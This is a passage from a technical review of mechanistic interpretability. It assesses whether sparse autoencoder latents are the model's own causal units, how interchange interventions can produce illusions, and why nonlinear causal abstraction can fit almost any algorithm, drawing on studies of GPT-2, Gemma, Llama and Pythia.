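A latent could have a definite effect on the model even if it came from a somewhat arbitrary division of the space. This is simplest to test with latents that respond to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents whose decoder direction points towards the embedding of one token. They removed each latent's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of language model and SAE, removing these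 latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing random latents of similar strength.

Part of this effect could come from how they chose the latents. Subtracting a vector aligned with a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit, whatever the latent does in the model. They therefore also compared the latents with others equally well aligned with token embeddings, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

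But these effects are small, so "necessary" is a strong word for them. For latents for ordinary nouns, about half of the total, the logit fell by 0.06 on average, which lowers a token's odds by 6 percent. Only 13 percent of these latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. The effect was larger for number latents, where the logit fell by 0.52 on average.

Cho and colleagues also read the token's rank directly from the altered hidden vector. With Llama Scope, the rank stayed within about twice its original value for 96 to 98 percent of latents, so the rest of the vector still contained the token. With Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, this held for 62 to 71 percent of latents. The paper attributes the difference to how the SAEs were trained, but the language models also differ, which could explain it too.

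Comparisons within the same language model are more informative. For the same tokens, BatchTopK latents had larger effects than the JumpReLU latents of Gemma Scope. But when Cho and colleagues compared SAEs that differed only in their activation function, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than top-k latents. The activation function alone can't explain both results, so a latent's apparent importance must depend partly on other details of how the SAE was trained.

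The effects are larger where a latent is strongly active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, selected latents whose directions promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Removing each one on the passage that activated it most changed the logit of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of matched size. In the Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents met the selection criteria, so we can't infer from this result what the remaining latents do.

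### Selective latents with weak effects

A latent can match a concept closely without having much influence on the model's output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small SAE on the task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. For each of 16 names, he found a latent with an average activation of at least 30 when the name was the correct answer and at most 7 when it was the repeated name. Removing one of these latents lowered GPT-2's preference for the correct name by about 0.7 logits from 3.8 and barely affected sentences with other answers. After he removed 15 of them together, GPT-2 still chose the correct name 98.4 percent of the time.

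This test is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that GPT-2 has redundant ways to find the name, though the conclusion may be true. Each latent matters mainly for its own name, so removing 15 of them takes away only one or two relevant latents per sentence. Also, a loss of 0.7 logits rarely changes the answer when the lead is 3.8.

He also found that more selective latents tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56), but with only ten latents, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. His test with reworded sentences is more useful. When "John gave a book to" became "it was John who handed a book to", the latents were almost as active as before, but removing them had less than half the effect. The contribution of the main attention head hardly changed. A latent can therefore still reliably detect a name in sentences where it has little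 influence on the answer.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found some latents that had no visible effect on the model's output. They trained tiny transformers on artificial languages, one of which consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. To finish an expression correctly, the transformer has to track how many parts are still missing. One latent was active exactly when one part was missing. When they fixed it at its largest value, at zero and at minus its largest value, the transformer still produced the correct number of parts in every example they report. A latent for adjectives in a toy version of English also had no visible effect.

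The transformer must represent the count somehow, since more than 99 percent of its expressions were valid. The latent followed the count, but the researchers couldn't use it to set the count. Menon and colleagues therefore added a term to the SAE's loss. This term mixes the codes of two similar tokens and penalises the SAE if the model's output isn't the same mixture of the two tokens' outputs. With it, raising the adjective latent made nouns more likely, as it should in a language where only nouns can follow adjectives. But they found such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors don't depend on the rest of the sentence, and found none for the arithmetic language.

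### Simpler methods for steering and probing

If latents were the model's own units, they should also be useful in practice. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its hidden vectors, and a latent supplies such a direction. But in *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that even simple baselines steer language models better than SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite both as evidence that other methods often do better, and cite a 2025 probing study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues as evidence that SAEs don't generalise well to new settings.

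These comparisons bear more on whether SAEs are useful than on whether their latents belong to the model. Probes and distributed alignment search are both trained on the concept being tested, so they can outperform an SAE even if it has found real units. But since SAEs lose these comparisons, practical success can't serve as evidence that their latents are the right units.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. Liu and Deng's results fit this view. They chose latents by what the latents' directions promote instead of by what activates them, and found large effects. Munigety's reworded sentences show why choosing by activation alone can fail.

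### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a list of the features a model truly uses. Many useful descriptions are not unique. For example, a surveyor can measure positions along north and east, or along a street and at right angles to it, and get correct distances either way. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and others, who argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of latents, so differences between seeds are to be expected.

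This reply works for claims about the whole group of latents that covers a region, since two SAEs can divide the region differently and still agree on its boundaries. It doesn't support the claim that a single latent is the model's unit for a concept. Researchers usually label, remove and adjust latents one at a time, and the results can depend on the seed, the size of the SAE and the details of its training. Latents that reappear in most runs are a safer choice for such work, although they may still not have the expected effect.

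Another reply is that most of these experiments, like the tests on cities, don't measure whether SAEs can reveal unexpected concepts. For that purpose, a latent only has to give researchers a hypothesis they can test by changing the model's hidden vectors. It doesn't have to be unique, and a latent that appears in only some runs can do this as well as one that appears in all of them.

But failing to find a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding feature. If a third of the latents in one SAE are missing from eight others trained on the same data, any one SAE may miss features the model has, including one for deception. This is a problem for researchers who have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. Training several SAEs and pooling their latents would reduce the risk of missing a feature but not remove it, since Paulo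 and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one SAE fell only slowly as they added more seeds.

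## What a successful intervention leaves undecided

Suppose researchers copy the values of a few features from a model's run on one input into its run on another, and the model then gives the answer their algorithm predicts on 95 percent of pairs. This shows that the swaps have the predicted effects on those pairs. To conclude that the model runs the algorithm, we also have to assume that the swaps affected the answer through the same path the model uses in an ordinary run, that the search for features found the algorithm in the model rather than creating it, and that no rival algorithm would pass the same test.

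### A path that is normally idle

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input, so only h₃ carries x forward. In a transformer, h₁ and h₂ could be neurons inside an MLP, and h₃ could be the residual stream that carries x past the MLP.

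The table uses x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The "diagonal" is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes h₁ and h₂.

| Copied from the source | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, the whole MLP | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The dot product with the diagonal is 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source, only because h₁ differs. Copying the source's value into the base adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0). The change in h₁ has no effect, but the change in h₂ raises the output by 4. The same happens for every pair, so the diagonal has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, although the network never uses h₂.

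Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. The model has to represent whether the name it should predict came first or second. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to later heads through the residual stream, with no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov's group nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction in that MLP's hidden layer, and another in the residual stream for comparison. They swapped activations along each direction and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name this removed. A value above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

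| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part the later heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

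Copying one direction in the MLP removes almost half of the preference, while copying the entire layer removes none. Most of the one-direction effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the MLP's output, just as the diagonal depends on h₁. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer have no effect on the output.

Testing on held-out inputs doesn't reveal this problem. Makelov's group tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they even found a direction with a stronger effect.

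The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, so it would have failed on IIA alone. The group's experiments on facts are more worrying. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that cannot influence the output, and copying the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect.

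Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue in a 2024 reply that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice come from the way Makelov's group trained and tested the directions. The tiny network supports the point about the definition. The direction (1, −1, 2) has no effect on the output, and the dot product of (1, −1, −1) with the hidden vector is 0 on every input. Subtracting the second direction from the first gives (0, 0, 3), the direction of h₃, so the feature that really carries x is also a mixture of an ineffective direction and an idle one.

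Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation can exchange the two roles in this network, but argue that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. This makes the comparison with the whole layer the most useful check. If copying one direction has an effect but copying the whole layer has none, that direction is poor evidence for where the model keeps the information. The residual stream is a safer place to intervene, because every earlier contribution at that token position passes through it and none can bypass the swap.

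A mask can create the same illusion. Suppose one MLP neuron raises the logit of "Mary" and another lowers it by the same amount. Copying both neurons changes nothing, but a mask that selects only the first can change the answer.

### Values the model never produces

In the tiny network, every ordinary input gives a vector of the form (x, 0, x), but copying the diagonal gives (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. Something similar happened in GPT-2. Before the swap, the MLP's contribution along the direction that affects the later heads depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the swap, it depended on the order strongly and in the opposite way.

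But an unusual vector makes a swap invalid only if the unusual part affects the output. Copying h₃, the correct feature, gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. Here h₁ and h₃ don't match, but this is harmless because the output doesn't depend on h₁. In (3, 2, 1), h₂ is 2 instead of its usual 0, and the output does depend on h₂.

Interventions also have to create new combinations of attributes to be informative. If country and continent always changed together, as they do between Paris and Tokyo, researchers couldn't tell which features encode the country and which encode the continent. They can therefore allow unusual vectors, but compare the values after the swap with ordinary values along the directions that affect the output.

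A stricter check is possible when the new combination is itself a valid input. If a model adds three numbers, copying the first number from 5 + 1 + 1 into 2 + 3 + 4 should produce the same hidden vector as running the model on 5 + 3 + 4. Researchers can run the model on 5 + 3 + 4 and compare the two vectors. They can't do this for a city in both Japan and Europe, because no such input exists.

### Steering without a source input

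In steering, researchers choose the change to a hidden vector instead of copying values from another input. Adding (0, 2, 0) to any hidden vector of the tiny network raises its output by 4. Researchers can therefore control the output completely by changing h₂, even though h₂ plays no part in how the network computes its answer. An interchange intervention on h₂ would have no effect, because h₂ is 0 for both the base and the source.

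In Geiger and colleagues' framework, a variable in an algorithm has a value on every ordinary input. The source input links the model's features to that value, as "30+47=" did for the carry. A steering experiment has no source input to make this link. It shows what happens when a researcher sets a feature to some value, but not what value the feature has on ordinary inputs or how the model computes that value.

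A causal model of the experiment has a variable for the value the researcher sets, but none for a step in the language model's own reasoning. That is enough if the aim is to change behaviour. However, even if setting a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the language model write about France, the model may use other features when it writes about France without the intervention.

### When the translation does the computing

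Causal abstraction allows any bijective translation of the hidden vector, not only rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without further limits, almost any algorithm fits almost any network, which makes the theory nearly trivial.

In a small example, a network receives two bits, p and q, and outputs True if they differ. At the layer we examine, the hidden vector is still (p, q), so the network hasn't compared the bits yet. The later layers treat a coordinate as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise, then compare the two.

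The proposed algorithm is wrong about this layer. According to the algorithm, one feature already holds the answer D, and another holds a copy of q that no longer matters. We choose a translation that exchanges (0, 1) and (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0) and (1, 0) unchanged. The first coordinate of its output equals D on every input.

| | Hidden vector | Translated vector (D, q) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
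| Base | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | True |
| Source | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | False |
| Base with D from the source | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | False |

All 16 pairs match the algorithm, whether we copy D, q or both. This works because the translation itself compares p and q to compute D on the way in, and on the way back it sets p to the value that makes the later layers give the required answer. No rotation passes this test. A linear map can't even convert (p, q) to (D, q), because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the map would have to send it to (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1) instead of (0, 1).

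The theorem of Sutter and colleagues rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- The hidden vector at every layer determines the input.
- Every layer has hidden vectors that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If the hidden vector determines the input, a translation can compute any variable from it. If every output is reachable, the translation can find a vector that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, the kind researchers usually perform. Sutter's group also proves that, ignoring rounding, the hidden vectors of a transformer with random starting weights almost surely determine the input.

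The theorem only shows that a suitable translation exists. Finding one could require perfect knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. They therefore tested whether a reversible neural network can be trained to perform such a translation.

One experiment used the hierarchical equality task, which involves two separate comparisons. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer of a small network, which suggested that the network had stopped storing the separate comparisons there. With the nonlinear translation, IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where this happened. The most complex translation reached an IIA of over 80 percent even when the network had random weights.

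They also studied the names task in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. The nonlinear translation reached an IIA of 100 percent in untrained models of every size. This result goes further than the theorem, since untrained models don't solve the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation scored nearly 100 percent throughout training. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely.

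Training failed for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object. IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because the reversible network was too small. More importantly, the translations for the names task failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. New inputs can therefore reveal that a translation has memorised its answers, but new sentences with familiar names were not enough to do so here, so the inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way.

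Restricting the translation to rotations gives only partial protection. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, and DAS can beat chance in random networks with large hidden vectors. The restriction also assumes that models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. This makes rotations a sensible default, but most studies have searched only with linear maps, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist.

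An SAE's encoder is also nonlinear, but this is less of a concern because researchers train it without the task's answers, so it can't learn the proposed algorithm. Only the mask is fitted to those answers, but it selects from thousands of latents, so it could still overfit and needs to be tested on held-out inputs.

The nonlinear extensions of DAS in the 2025 competition learned from the answers, so they need the extra controls that Arad and colleagues asked for. One control could be to train the same method on an untrained copy of the model. If it scores as well on that copy, the high score reflects the method. Researchers can also report how the score changes with the size of the translation, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem and never agreed on a solution.

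### Rival algorithms

Several explanations can pass the same test even when the translation is simple. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and others showing that many algorithms can align with a single network. Circuits have the same problem when either of two routes is enough to produce the right answer.

Some of these explanations are compatible. For the early layers of the GPT-2 that adds three numbers, a causal model with only the total is a less detailed description than separate models of X, Y and Z. Explanations conflict when two algorithms give the same answers through different steps.

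Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of A, B and C is a comparison between two tokens. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answer but uses different intermediate steps.

The right pair of inputs can distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose A and B are true and C is false in the base input, while only C is true in the source input. The answer is True for both inputs. If the copied features encode "A and B", their value changes from true to false, and the answer becomes False because C is false in the base. If they encode "A or C" and "B or C", the answer stays True because both values are true in both inputs.

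Li and colleagues found a direction for "A and B" with almost perfect IIA, which supports the first formula. They report searches only for the parts of that formula, so searching for "A or C" and "B or C" as well would make the comparison more complete. The apparent carry feature in Llama showed why it is generally good to choose pairs on which rival hypotheses disagree.

### Finding the inputs on which an algorithm holds

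Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70 percent of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. The logic task shows that it can be misleading. Li's group began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer and found a direction for it with an IIA of 78 percent, but the direction seems to carry only C.

We can calculate the score such a direction should get if A, B and C are each true half the time. The algorithm predicts that the swap will produce the source's answer. If C is true in the source, it always will. If C is false in the source, it will only if "A and B" has the same value in the base and the source, which happens with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81 percent, close to the observed score.

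To find out what goes wrong in such cases, Li and colleagues use a four-step method:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find features that seem to carry the variable.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

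In the logic task, this gave one group where "A and B" is false and another where it is true, which suggested adding "A and B" as a variable. Repeating the procedure for "A and B" then revealed A as one of its parts.

Another experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position. Only 24 percent of pairs had a link. The group in which swaps worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, a pattern that earlier researchers had found by hand. On new prompts, a classifier that used the statement's position selected a group with an IIA of 90 percent, while one that used SAE latents selected a group with an IIA of 98 percent. The latents thus helped identify when the explanation applies,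 even though they weren't its variables.

High scores within a group can also be trivial. For the language spoken in a city, features learned by DAS in Llama-3.1-8B had an IIA of 14.3 percent on held-out data. The method found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the model's answer, so these scores don't show that the features encode language. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the features fail to represent language in general. The score for the group where "A and B" is true has the same weakness, because the answer is always True. In the Gemma group, the position varies, so the high score is informative.

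The classifier also matters because inputs selected for their successful swaps will have a high IIA. Testing whether the classifier can predict which group new inputs belong to shows whether the pattern holds beyond the selected inputs.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues use such groups to build a better explanation. In their combined causal models, each input activates the variables of one simple model and leaves those of the others without a value. For example, a combined model might add X and Y first if X is at most 3, Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and all three numbers at once if X is larger.

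The procedure tests every pair of inputs with each simple model. It then finds the largest group of inputs on which one model reaches a chosen IIA, assigns the group to that model, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end get a model with no inner variable.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with 64 logical expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)". The network could evaluate the part in brackets first, or rewrite the expression as "X or (not Y)" by De Morgan's laws. When they required every swap within a group to succeed at layer 10, single models covered at most half of the inputs in the highlighted examples, while combined models covered 75 or 88 percent. When they required an IIA of only 80 percent, every single and combined model covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not be used to tell the explanations apart.

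The larger coverage doesn't show that GPT-2 switches between algorithms. The procedure forms groups from the swaps that succeed and scores only swaps within each group, and a combination of models has more chances to fit than a single model. Evidence for switching would require a rule that predicts which algorithm the network will use on a new input, and therefore which swaps will fail.
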